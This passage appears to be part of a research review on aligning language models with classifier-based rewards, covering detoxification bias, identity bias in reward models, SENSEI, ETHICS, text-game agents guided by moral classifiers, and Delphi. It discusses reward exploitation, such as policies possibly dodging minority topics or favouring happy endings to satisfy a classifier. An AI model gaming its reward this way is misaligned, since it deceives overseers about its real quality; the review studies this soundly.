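| European Americans | 0.462 / 0.214 | 83.6 / 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.499 / 0.220 | 83.4 / 78.2 |
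| Asian Americans | 0.455 / 0.220 | 81.4 / 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.505 / 0.233 | 81.1 / 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.493 / 0.243 | 71.2 / 95.1 |

Detoxification made text about every group less toxic, and the toxicity gap between text about African Americans and text about European Americans shrank from 0.037 to 0.006. This addresses one concern, that detoxified models might still write more toxic text about minorities.

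But Perspective supplied all these scores, and it may share the reward classifier's errors. A policy that avoids harmless mentions of a minority could therefore score better on both classifiers. The study has no human ratings to show whether this happened.

The perplexity figures from Faal and colleagues cannot show whether their model's text about minorities became more fluent or more generic. They measure how predictable the model's own continuations were, whereas Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text that people had written about minorities or in minority dialects. A model that followed every mention of a minority with a bland sentence about something else would do well on Faal and colleagues' measure. Perplexity fell by 9% for prompts about Latino Americans and by 6% for those about African Americans, but by less than 1% for those about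 European Americans.

The published examples fit either explanation. GPT-2 continued "Two Asian girls are talking about" with sex, drug use and violence. The trained model's continuation was about a film, its studio and the project's key players, and did not return to the girls. Its continuation of "I see a Black woman with" stayed on the subject and gave the woman a large family. Five examples are too few to show how often the model changes the subject.

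The study therefore does not measure whether the model still writes about minorities as often or as well as before, and it includes no test of African-American English. The low toxicity scores on the BOLD prompts are a real result, but they do not resolve the main objection from 2021.

### Identity bias in current reward models

The reward models behind today's chat assistants learn mostly from comparisons between responses. They could also have learned to penalize mentions of minorities if the responses that people rejected as harmful mentioned minorities unusually often.

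In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words for minorities were among the lowest-scoring tokens, along with slurs and words for violent crimes. In one model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of about 128,000 tokens.

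The name of any group of people is an odd answer to this question, so a low score is not necessarily wrong. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 among the models. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as names, but the gap is very large. Christian and colleagues suspect that the gap is a side effect of training for harmlessness, but poor documentation of the training data makes this hard to check.

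A reward model can also go too far in avoiding prejudice. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer stereotypes about gender and occupation. The models that avoid stereotypes most strongly even prefer an irrelevant response to a coherent but stereotypical one. Training on such a reward would encourage a policy to change the subject. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its bias about gender or occupation.

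The evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 benchmark items that a rule-based program had converted into African-American English. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate on the converted items, and all 17 gave higher scores to the white-associated versions. They also preferred replies in white-associated English when the prompt was in African-American English. But speakers of the dialect had found text from one of the conversion tools only moderately natural, so the models may partly have penalised awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, nine models favoured African-American English, six favoured white-associated English and two showed no clear preference.

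It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend. In one example, a reward model scored a refusal higher when someone asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in white-associated English, but scored a response revealing the PIN higher when the request was in African-American English.

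Bias can also favour a minority. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, with users' upvotes as the labels. They added a short statement of identity to otherwise identical answers. The model preferred the answer with "I am a woman" to the one with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" to "I am white" about 79% of the time. When only the worse of two answers began with "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. Adding modified examples to the training data reduced the effect.

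Whether such a bias reaches the policy depends on where the identity appears. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a current reward model with pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The same answer scored about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so any amount that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt cancels out.

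A second part of the bias does not cancel out. Answers the language model had written for a particular group got an extra bonus when the prompt named that group, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO can therefore teach the model to answer different groups differently. A penalty on words or dialect in the response would also not cancel out, because only some responses to a prompt would contain those words or that dialect.

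Demir and colleagues then measured the effect of this in training, which gives direct evidence about reinforcement learning that the 2021 studies lack. They took a 4-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on conversations without references to people, and trained it on prompts where race and gender should make no difference. The reward rose, but so did the differences between groups in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. According to three other language models used as judges, the written answers also differed more in advice, tone and assumed ability, and contained more uncalled-for remarks about race or gender.

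The experiment used a general preference model instead of a toxicity classifier, had no human raters, and measured unequal answers rather than avoidance of a topic. It still shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a reward model's bias even when the language model starts with little bias of its own.

The researchers' most successful remedy adjusts the reward to close the gap between the two groups. It swaps the words for race or gender in the answers written for one group, scores the edited answers under the other group's prompt, and compares them with the answers written for that other group. This kept most of the gain in helpfulness and gave the best results with the three judges. The differences between groups still grew during training, but more slowly.

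A separate reward for avoiding bias may repeat the toxicity classifiers' mistakes about minorities. *BiasGRPO* (2026) trained a reward model to score social bias and tested it on 1,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts. The model agreed with Perspective's identity-attack score better than the alternatives did, which *BiasGRPO* treated as a sign of quality. But a model that makes the same mistakes about minorities as Perspective would also be expected to agree closely with it.

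## Rewarding text that a classifier judges to be moral

The classifier trained on a children's comic judged one sentence at a time, without knowing the situation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, gave their classifier both the situation and the response. Their method, SENSEI, uses reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 medium (340 million parameters) to respond to a situation with text that a classifier rates as moral, reasonable or non-toxic. The researchers also had people rate the results, and these ratings differed from the classifier's scores.

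### Three sets of good and bad examples

Crowdworkers wrote the texts in the first dataset, *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), instead of labelling existing ones. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose one of three social norms and invented a situation and a person with a goal. The worker then described one way of reaching the goal that respects the norm, one that violates it, and the consequence of each, so the labels came with the texts. A validation round reduced about 14,000 stories to 12,000. Of the 130 writers, 98.5% lived in the United States.

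In one item, Miles needs help getting to the airport in a wheelchair and calls his friend Amy. In the good continuation Amy agrees to take him, and in the bad one she stays at home to watch television. Even after ordinary training on the dataset, GPT-2 had a slightly lower loss on the bad continuation (0.019 against 0.023), meaning it assigned the refusal a higher probability.

The second dataset is the deontology part of ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. It has 25,356 examples of reasonable and unreasonable responses. For instance, someone taking children to the zoo should check the weather but should not bring food for the animals.

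The third dataset consists of 10,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, labeled by Perspective instead of people. Liu and colleagues counted a text as good if its prompt and continuation both scored below 0.5, and as bad if both scored above. The prompt alone therefore reveals the label, so a classifier could do well on this data without learning to judge continuations.

### From one score to a signal for every word

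The researchers trained a separate classifier for each dataset, using RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. The classifiers had F1 scores, out of 100, of 95.3 for Moral Stories, 83.2 for deontology and 88.5 for toxicity. F1 combines the share of good examples that a classifier labels as good with the share of examples labeled as good that are actually good.

The score for Moral Stories may partly reflect a shortcut based on sentiment. Emelin and colleagues had told the writers to avoid morally charged words when describing actions, but the writers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral ones unhappy consequences. Their classifier was right 79–84% of the time when it was given only the action and 98–99% when it was also given the consequence, a near-perfect result that they attribute to sentiment. SENSEI's examples also include consequences, so its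 classifier may partly reward happy ones.

For a situation x and a response y, the reward is

r = σ(log f(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If f is the classifier's probability p that the response is good, the formula simplifies to r = p/(1 + p), which runs from 0 to 0.5. Raising p from 0.10 to 0.19 adds 0.069 to the reward, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.024. If f is the odds instead, p/(1 − p), the formula gives p, which fits the paper's description of the reward better.

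Either way, the reward arrives only after the last word, although in the bad continuation of Amy's story the word "doesn't" settles the matter near the beginning. SENSEI therefore adds a critic, a small output layer on GPT-2 that plays the part of PPO's value function and estimates the final reward after each token. Training brings its estimate V(sₜ) for the text so far, sₜ, as close as possible to

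rₜ = r − KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where the KL penalty compares the original model's predictions for the next token with the policy's. It runs in the same direction as Quark's. A well-trained critic might estimate 0.3 after "Amy", 0.45 after "Amy agrees" and 0.1 after "Amy doesn't".

The actor is GPT-2 itself, the policy. For each token, training adds up the reward and the critic's estimates for the text that follows, giving less weight to estimates further ahead. An estimate 20 tokens away counts about 36% as much as the current one, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The actor's loss is

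−(π/π₀) · Q + 0.1 · log π,

where Q is this sum and π and π₀ are the new and original probabilities of the token. Reducing the loss makes tokens with a high Q more likely, while the second term keeps the policy from becoming too certain. "Agrees" thus gets a stronger push than "doesn't" at the point where the two stories diverge. Without the critic, the share of responses that the classifier accepted fell from 93.5% to 87.4% on Moral Stories and from 93.1% to 79.8% on deontology.

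Training stopped when the reward had not risen for three passes through the data. This took 120 passes for Moral Stories, 54 for deontology and 21 for toxicity. This rule cannot detect over-optimisation, because training continues as long as the classifier's score improves.

### The classifier's verdict and people's ratings

Liu and colleagues used the same classifiers for the reward and for their main measure, "alignment accuracy", the share of responses that the classifier labels as good. They also recruited 210 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a text was aligned with the given value. The table lists alignment accuracy first and the average human rating second.

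| Method | Moral Stories | Deontology | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all examples, good and bad | 55.8% / 4.77 | 69.8% / 4.57 | 70.3% / 5.23 |
| Training on good examples only | 60.4% / 5.22 | 70.4% / 4.85 | 79.2% / 5.25 |
| DialoGPT (writes several candidates and picks one with a second model) | 75.3% / 4.81 | 85.3% / 4.73 | 82.2% / 5.45 |
| SENSEI | 93.5% / 5.25 | 93.1% / 4.91 | 90.3% / 5.61 |

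People rated SENSEI significantly higher than the first method on all three datasets. Its texts seemed slightly less like human writing than the first method's, but the difference was not significant.

On Moral Stories, however, plain training on the good examples achieved 0.45 of SENSEI's 0.48-point gain in human ratings, but only 4.6 of its 37.7-point gain in classifier accuracy. DialoGPT also scored well above plain training in classifier accuracy, although people preferred plain training. The same reversal occurred on deontology. A difference in scales cannot explain a reversed order, so classifier accuracy does not reliably predict which method people will find more moral.

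The size of the gap between the two measures is much harder to interpret. Accuracy counts how many responses cross a threshold, so it would jump if training moved many responses from just below the threshold to just above it, even though people might hardly notice a change. A rating of 5.25 also cannot be converted into a percentage of moral texts. The raters judged morality in general, while the classifier was trained on stories about particular norms, so people could rate a bland response that ignores the norm as moral when the classifier would not. Asking people to label the same responses as good or bad, as Peng and colleagues had done for GPT-2's stories, would have put both results on one scale.

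The ratings also don't show that SENSEI and plain training on good examples are equally good. The researchers tested each method only against the first method. Each participant answered 16 questions, or about 93 answers per average if every answer was a single rating. With a standard deviation of 1.5, each average would have a standard error of about 0.16, so either method could really be better by a few tenths even though the measured difference was 0.03.

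Reward exploitation could plausibly explain the high accuracy, especially if the classifier rewards happy endings. A third measure, ROUGE-L, is consistent with this. It measures how much a response overlaps with the good continuation a person wrote, and SENSEI scored 18.5, only slightly higher than the 18.3 for plain training on good examples. But overlap is a crude measure of morality, and the paper does not analyse what kinds of response the classifier accepted and people did not.

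On toxicity, people did prefer SENSEI to plain training on good examples, by 5.61 to 5.25. Perhaps a text's wording reveals toxicity more directly than it reveals whether an action is moral.

### When the classifier does help

Classifiers trained on Moral Stories can improve text as judged by people. Emelin and colleagues had BART, another pretrained language model, write ten possible actions for each situation and kept the one that a classifier rated best. When the action was supposed to follow the norm, human raters found that 86% of the chosen actions did, compared with 69% without the classifier. Choosing from ten candidates leaves less room to exploit the classifier's flaws than 120 passes of training. This classifier also judged actions without their consequences, which removes the most obvious shortcut. However, the raters were experienced contributors to Moral Stories, so they probably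 shared the moral views reflected in the dataset.

Some of the SENSEI researchers made human ratings the main result of a later study, *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which trained GPT-2 to turn an immoral response into a moral one through a series of edits. On Moral Stories, people rated the improvement 2.48 out of 7 on average for a model trained on all examples, 2.70 for one trained only on good examples, and 3.80 for one trained on edits. Adding reinforcement learning to the edit training, with a classifier's score as the reward, raised the average to 4.85.

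Plain training on good examples sometimes falls well short of a more elaborate method. But the classifier in this study rewarded revisions that fitted the situation, and its negative examples were moral revisions taken from other stories. The result therefore supports using a classifier to keep responses relevant more than using one to judge morality.

### Does one value carry over to another?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one value would do well on others. They used the three original datasets and two small ones, one about being helpful, honest and harmless (178 items) and one about truthfulness (299 items). The first figure in each cell is for SENSEI and the second is for plain training on good examples.

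| Trained on | Morality | Deontology | Non-toxicity | Helpful, honest, harmless | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 93% / 60% | 87% / 32% | 66% / 36% | 76% / 55% | 45% / 31% |
| Deontology | 76% / 47% | 93% / 70% | 56% / 41% | 53% / 35% | 55% / 29% |
| Non-toxicity | 59% / 55% | 60% / 53% | 90% / 79% | 80% / 64% | 53% / 49% |

SENSEI transferred better in every case. After training on Moral Stories, it scored 87% on deontology, while GPT-2 scored 70% after plain training on the deontology examples themselves. The model may have learned something general about good conduct, or the two classifiers may share a preference, for example for sensible-sounding, positive text, that a model could satisfy on both datasets. There are no human ratings for the transfer tests, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

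Models trained on morality or non-toxicity had the weakest results for truthfulness, which makes sense because a kind or polite answer can still be false.

### Norms that age

Liu and colleagues warn that SENSEI can copy outdated norms from its examples and cannot detect when this happens. Some norms in Moral Stories are also narrower than the label "moral" suggests. In one story, James wants to eat lunch at his desk in an open-plan office. The moral action is buying a salad, and the immoral one is buying curry from an Indian takeaway, because the smell annoys his colleagues. A classifier trained on such stories may reward a model for treating some cuisines as impolite.

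*Second Thoughts are Best* notes that such a model would need new examples and retraining as values change. It also found that raters' politics affected their ratings. On a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.16 points with each step towards Republican. Across the whole scale, this adds up to 0.7–1.0 points, more than the 0.48 points that SENSEI gained on Moral Stories.

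### Language models as labellers

Language models can now supply new labels in place of crowdworkers. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas, each with two possible answers. Three language-model judges then decided by majority vote which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or achievement, each answer expressed. The researchers turned these answers into training pairs for other language models. They justify the automatic labels by citing earlier comparisons with people.

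Such comparisons give very different figures depending on what people are asked to do. For *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude identified the values expressed in 308,210 conversations, and human reviewers accepted 98.8% of a sample of its labels. The reviewers only had to approve a suggestion, like the people who checked GPT-4o's labels for the comic. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports a stricter test, using 1,000 Russian texts that two language models had already labelled. Two people from a group of twelve each chose one of ten values for each text. At least one of the two chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. Overall, 78.1% of the individual judgements matched the models' label.

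In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a language-model judge of values agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.62, compared with 0.75–0.81 between two people. People agree much less on harder questions. When three people read the same 100 dilemmas for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), their agreement on which action was preferable had a kappa of only 0.32–0.36, so no single label could match all of them well.

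A model's ratings can also match people's ratings more closely than people's ratings match each other. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated how strongly social media posts expressed 19 values. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.201. The correlation between people's ratings and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.165 without extra training and 0.294 after fine-tuning on average ratings for posts that people largely agreed about.

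The fine-tuned model may do well because it predicts the average rating, which does not require it to be a better judge than a person. Suppose each rating equals a shared average plus an independent personal deviation with variance v. The expected squared difference is then 2v between two people's ratings, but only v between a person's rating and a perfect prediction of the average. Adjusting the predictions to each person with 25 extra questions raised the correlation to 0.334.

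Agreement figures also don't show the direction of the errors, which matters when the labels become rewards. In *The Culture Within* (2026), language models judging whether a response fits a cultural norm agreed with about 86% of human labels, and were stricter than the human label in about 86% of the disagreements. By contrast, Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, found that models detect moral themes more readily than people do. The models missed 19% of the themes on average, compared with 53% for people, but had more false alarms (16% against 10%). These error rates were measured against a statistical estimate of the right labels that was based partly on the models' own answers.

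People and models can give the same correct label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models judged 500 items from ETHICS. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88–89% of all items and 88–94% of the deontology items. In one deontology item, a driver refuses to pay a toll in cash because the car is stolen. People and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. A judge that rejects the excuse because of the theft may wrongly reject a relevant excuse that sounds bad.

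In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) at Google DeepMind used a small Gemma-4 model's own moral judgements as its reward. The model wrote arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and chose the better argument in each pair. Before training, they tested the model on other arguments, which crowdworkers had rated. It gave a consistent preference in about two thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those preferences matched the crowdworkers' ratings.

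After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before. The reward had favoured words such as "must" and "should", so the model learned to sound more decisive without judging better.

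## Moral classifiers that guide agents in text games

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "go west" and reads what happens next. A program can learn to play for points while a moral classifier steers it away from bad actions. If people have separately marked which actions in the game are wrong, researchers can count how many of those the program took. The people who marked the actions are different from those who labeled the classifier's training data, whereas SENSEI's main measure came from the same classifiers as its reward.

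The largest early study of this kind took its classifier from ETHICS, the benchmark whose deontology part SENSEI also used.

### Writing and labelling ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense part consists of first-person accounts of an action, and a classifier has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done it.

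About 10,000 of these accounts are short scenarios written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similarly worded one in which the narrator does not. Another 11,000 come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

The ETHICS researchers wanted only clear cases. Five other workers relabelled each short scenario, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four of them agreed. A Reddit post needed at least 100 votes, with 95% on the same side. The researchers also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS therefore leaves out disputed items, whereas Wulczyn and colleagues had recorded disagreement over Wikipedia comments as a fraction.

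A classifier trained on these labels therefore gets almost no examples of disagreement. To test whether classifiers could still detect disputed cases, the researchers collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the votes were split roughly evenly. The best of three classifiers assigned higher confidence to a clear case than to a disputed one only 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An agent guided by such a classifier would get a verdict on a contested question with little indication that people disagree about it.

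ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one. To build the hard set, the researchers trained small relatives of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the items, measured their errors on the rest, and repeated this until they had a score for every item. The items with the largest errors went into the hard set. The results for two parts of the benchmark were as follows, as percentages correct:

| Model | Commonsense: ordinary / hard | Deontology: ordinary / hard |
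|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 6.3 / 6.3 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 / 48.7 | 38.8 / 10.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 / 63.4 | 60.3 / 30.8 |
| GPT-3, with examples in its prompt | 73.3 / 66.0 | 15.9 / 9.5 |

The deontology figures look low because a model scores only if it classifies every item in a group of related items correctly. With four items per group, a score of 60.3% corresponds to classifying about 88% of individual items correctly, if the errors are independent.

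The hard set exaggerates how badly these classifiers would do on new everyday cases, because it consists of items that similar models got wrong. This is why BERT-base does slightly worse than guessing on the commonsense part. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, lost only 7 points, and no similar model was used in the filter. The ordinary items also went through an extra round of agreement checks, so the hard set may contain more wrong labels. Still, the classifiers' drop on the hard set shows that much of their accuracy on ordinary items came from cues that small models can pick up easily.

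Small changes in wording could also reverse a classification. BERT-base gave a 37% probability of wrongdoing to "I advised her to get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool" and 63% to the same sentence with "commanded". When the sentence named the woman, changing Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. Such errors matter more when a classifier guides an agent than when it is scored on a test, because an agent can often achieve the same thing with differently worded commands.

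English-speaking workers in India later relabelled the short scenarios in the commonsense test set, and their majority verdict matched 93.9% of the labels. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. However, the high agreement is less surprising because disputed cases had already been removed, so it provides little evidence about how much moral judgments in general differ between countries.

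### A deduction for immoral commands

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 text adventures from Infocom, a leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. Crowdworkers could not do this because it required reading more than 400,000 lines of source code in a specialised programming language. Students on the research team did it instead, writing 3,712 annotations over six months. Each annotation records whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. The students marked an action as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it.

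The games often reward bad behaviour. In the benchmark's expert solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are annotated as immoral.

The plain agent in the study, CALM, uses GPT-2, fine-tuned on transcripts of people playing other games, to propose commands that make sense in the current scene. A second network estimates the value Q of each proposed command, roughly the number of points the agent will earn from then on if it chooses that command. The agent then samples a command with probability proportional to exp(Q).

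To guide this agent, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on the commonsense part of ETHICS and used its verdict to lower the value of commands:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[ f(a) > τ ].

Here c is the situation, a is the command and f(a) is the classifier's immorality score. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ = 10 and τ = 0.39. Because the probabilities depend on exp(Q), deducting 10 makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, which effectively bans it.

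In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, for example, the player meets a blind guard who has just taken off his sunglasses. Suppose GPT-2 proposes "get glasses", "go west" and "wait", which have values of 3, 2 and 1. The plain agent chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier receives the sentence "I get glasses." If its score is 0.5, the command's value falls from 3 to −7, and the probabilities become less than 0.01%, 73% and 27%. If the score is 0.3, the values and probabilities stay the same.

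The annotations count "get glasses" as attempted theft, but the classifier receives only the command, not the scene, and getting glasses is usually not theft. In this scene, "go west" is also wrong because it takes the player into a restricted part of the circus, which no classifier could tell from the words "I go west." If the classifier correctly flagged "get glasses" but missed "go west," the agent would become about three times as likely to trespass.

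### What classifier error costs

The researchers measured immorality by adding up the seriousness of all harmful actions towards others in a game session of up to 100 commands. They started each game from five different points and averaged over all 25 games. For comparison, they also replaced the classifier with the true annotations and left the rest of the agent unchanged.

| Agent | Immorality per session | Share of available points earned |
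|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Guided by the classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Guided by the true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%, with reductions in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64%, but that is how much higher the plain agent's immorality was than the guided agent's.) The true annotations removed almost all of the immorality. The classifier achieved a reduction of 1.23 out of a possible 3.00, and its errors account for the remaining 1.77.

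Those errors are mostly unsurprising, because the classifier ranked an immoral command above a harmless one only 72.5% of the time, although it had classified about 90% of the ordinary ETHICS items correctly. The researchers chose a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of harmless commands. If the scores for harmless and immoral commands followed bell curves of equal width, that threshold would catch only about a third of the immoral ones. The researchers used the games' own annotations to set the threshold, so only the classifier's training was independent of the evaluation.

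The 1.77 combines at least two kinds of error. Some errors are bad moral judgments, which a better classifier would avoid. Others, as with "go west", come from missing information and would remain even if the classifier judged every sentence as people do. The experiment cannot separate the two kinds because the true annotations depend on what happens in the game.

None of these agents got far enough to test properly whether good behaviour reduces progress, though it does not seem to in these results. The expert solutions earn all the points with an immorality of 14.12, and an agent that could finish the games would have to choose between points and good conduct much more often. *Zork I* is a possible example, since the player earns points there by breaking into a house and stealing from it. The agent guided by the true annotations earned 2.57% of the points in that game, and the plain agent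 earned 5.32%.

The researchers also tried using the classifier's verdict as a reward, deducting 0.5 whenever the agent took an action that the classifier flagged. Immorality fell only to 2.15, and only to 1.26 with the true annotations. An agent that learns from rewards has to do something wrong before it can learn to avoid it. The deduction was also much smaller than the 10 points in the other method, so the comparison does not show that rewards are inherently worse. The researchers also point out an advantage of rewards, which can take an action's consequences into account.

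Subtracting 10 times the classifier's raw score also worked badly, with immorality at 2.42 and progress down to 3.08%. Without a threshold, a harmless command with a score of 0.2 loses 2 points and becomes about seven times less likely, so small errors interfere with every choice.

### How true are the true annotations?

All these figures depend on the students' annotations. Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenes and agreed completely on the broad category, but they worked from a shared list of examples. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) checked the annotations with crowdworkers who had no part in the project, collecting five judgments on each of 210 scenes. The crowdworkers saw each scene with the 15 turns that led up to it.

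The crowdworkers considered 81% of the scenes morally relevant. They agreed with the students about whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, and about all the details, including seriousness, only 24% of the time. They did not agree well with each other either. Krippendorff's alpha for whether the action was good or bad was 0.30, lower than the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from context. The students marked breaking a window as bad wherever it occurred in the code, while a crowdworker who had read the previous 15 turns might have seen a good reason for it. Whatever the cause, some of the classifier's apparent errors in the games are disagreements between these two groups about what is wrong. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore ignored seriousness in their experiments and counted only whether an action was good or bad.

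### GALAD moves the judgment into training

Ammanabrolu and colleagues then built an agent called GALAD, which relies on Delphi, a model of moral judgment trained on 1.7 million crowd labels. With 11 billion parameters, Delphi was too slow to consult at every step of a game. They used it instead to weight the examples from which a small GPT-2 learns to propose commands. The examples came from recorded games by people and by programs that already knew the solutions, and none of these games were among the 25 in the test. For each situation c and command a, the loss was

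L = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · ( −log π(a | c) ),

where P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that situation, and λ scales the whole term.

This resembles the loss that Peng and colleagues printed for training GPT-2 on social norms, but here the weight is largest for acceptable text, as it should be. The weights come from Delphi and also depend on the situation, which the ETHICS classifier never received. The training is imitation of selected examples rather than reinforcement learning. It pushes even the worst command up slightly, and that command becomes rarer only because the others are pushed up more. Another part of the agent then uses Q-learning to find which of the proposed commands earn points.

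| Agent | Harm per session | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (CALM) | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Guided by the ETHICS classifier | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| Guided by the ETHICS classifier, with GALAD's example games | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD, also guided by the true annotations | 0.45 | 3.52% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they leave out the seriousness of the harm and include harm to the player. In the table, GALAD did 15% less harm than the agent guided by the ETHICS classifier. The 25% reduction in the paper's abstract is in harm relative to progress in the game.

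The third row is a fairer comparison because both agents learned from the same example games. After training on the extra games, GPT-2 proposed more commands that work, and the harm done by the agent with the ETHICS classifier rose from 1.48 to 2.16. GALAD did 42% less harm than that agent. The ETHICS classifier's success in the first study therefore depended partly on which commands GPT-2 proposed.

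The researchers also added a penalty to GALAD's reward, based on a smaller version of Delphi. The agent then did more harm (1.53) and made less progress (2.45%). They argue that an agent struggles to optimise two conflicting goals at once, and that removing bad options before it starts learning to play is easier. Both studies got worse results from putting a moral score in the reward than from using the same kind of score elsewhere in the agent. But each reports only one penalty size, and a better-chosen one might have worked better.

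### Delphi in public

Delphi's training labels come mainly from existing datasets, including Moral Stories and the commonsense part of ETHICS. Most of the labellers were educated white Americans. The model takes a description of an action and outputs a short verdict. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and people soon found that some of its verdicts were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how the institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards terms that visitors had to accept. It also gives an example in which Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

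Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that correcting bad answers, which is possible at least in principle, would not solve the problem. They make this criticism of both Delphi and ETHICS.

They argue that such a model can, at best, learn to predict how the people who supplied the labels would have judged a situation at the time. Its predictions would then describe those people's opinions, which a survey could also do. But the model outputs sentences like "it's wrong", which tell people what they ought to do. An earlier version of the paper, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), therefore calls Delphi "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", although Delphi's makers claimed it was descriptive.

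Talat and colleagues then question whether an average can have this authority. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no answer that can be checked this way, so averaging just treats the most common view as correct. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in parts of Europe, and to past majorities that accepted slavery. Societies gave up such views because people argued against them, and nobody can argue with a trained model or hold it responsible. A crowdworker can answer for a judgment, but the model combines many people's judgments into new ones that none of them made.

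They also doubt that all the labels are moral judgments. For example, Delphi labels it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is health advice.

### The defence of Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain their position most fully in the journal version of their work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They maintain that Delphi describes the judgments of particular people, and they publish the labels without endorsing them as correct. They see this as a strength because researchers who write moral rules for a machine have to rely on their own values, and using a large collection of other people's judgments reduces that reliance.

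Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in people's judgments of many cases. Rawls later added that general principles of justice must be able to overrule popular judgments. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and agree that a model trained only on crowd labels will pick up the crowd's prejudices. They write that Delphi covers only the part of Rawls's method that starts from people's judgments.

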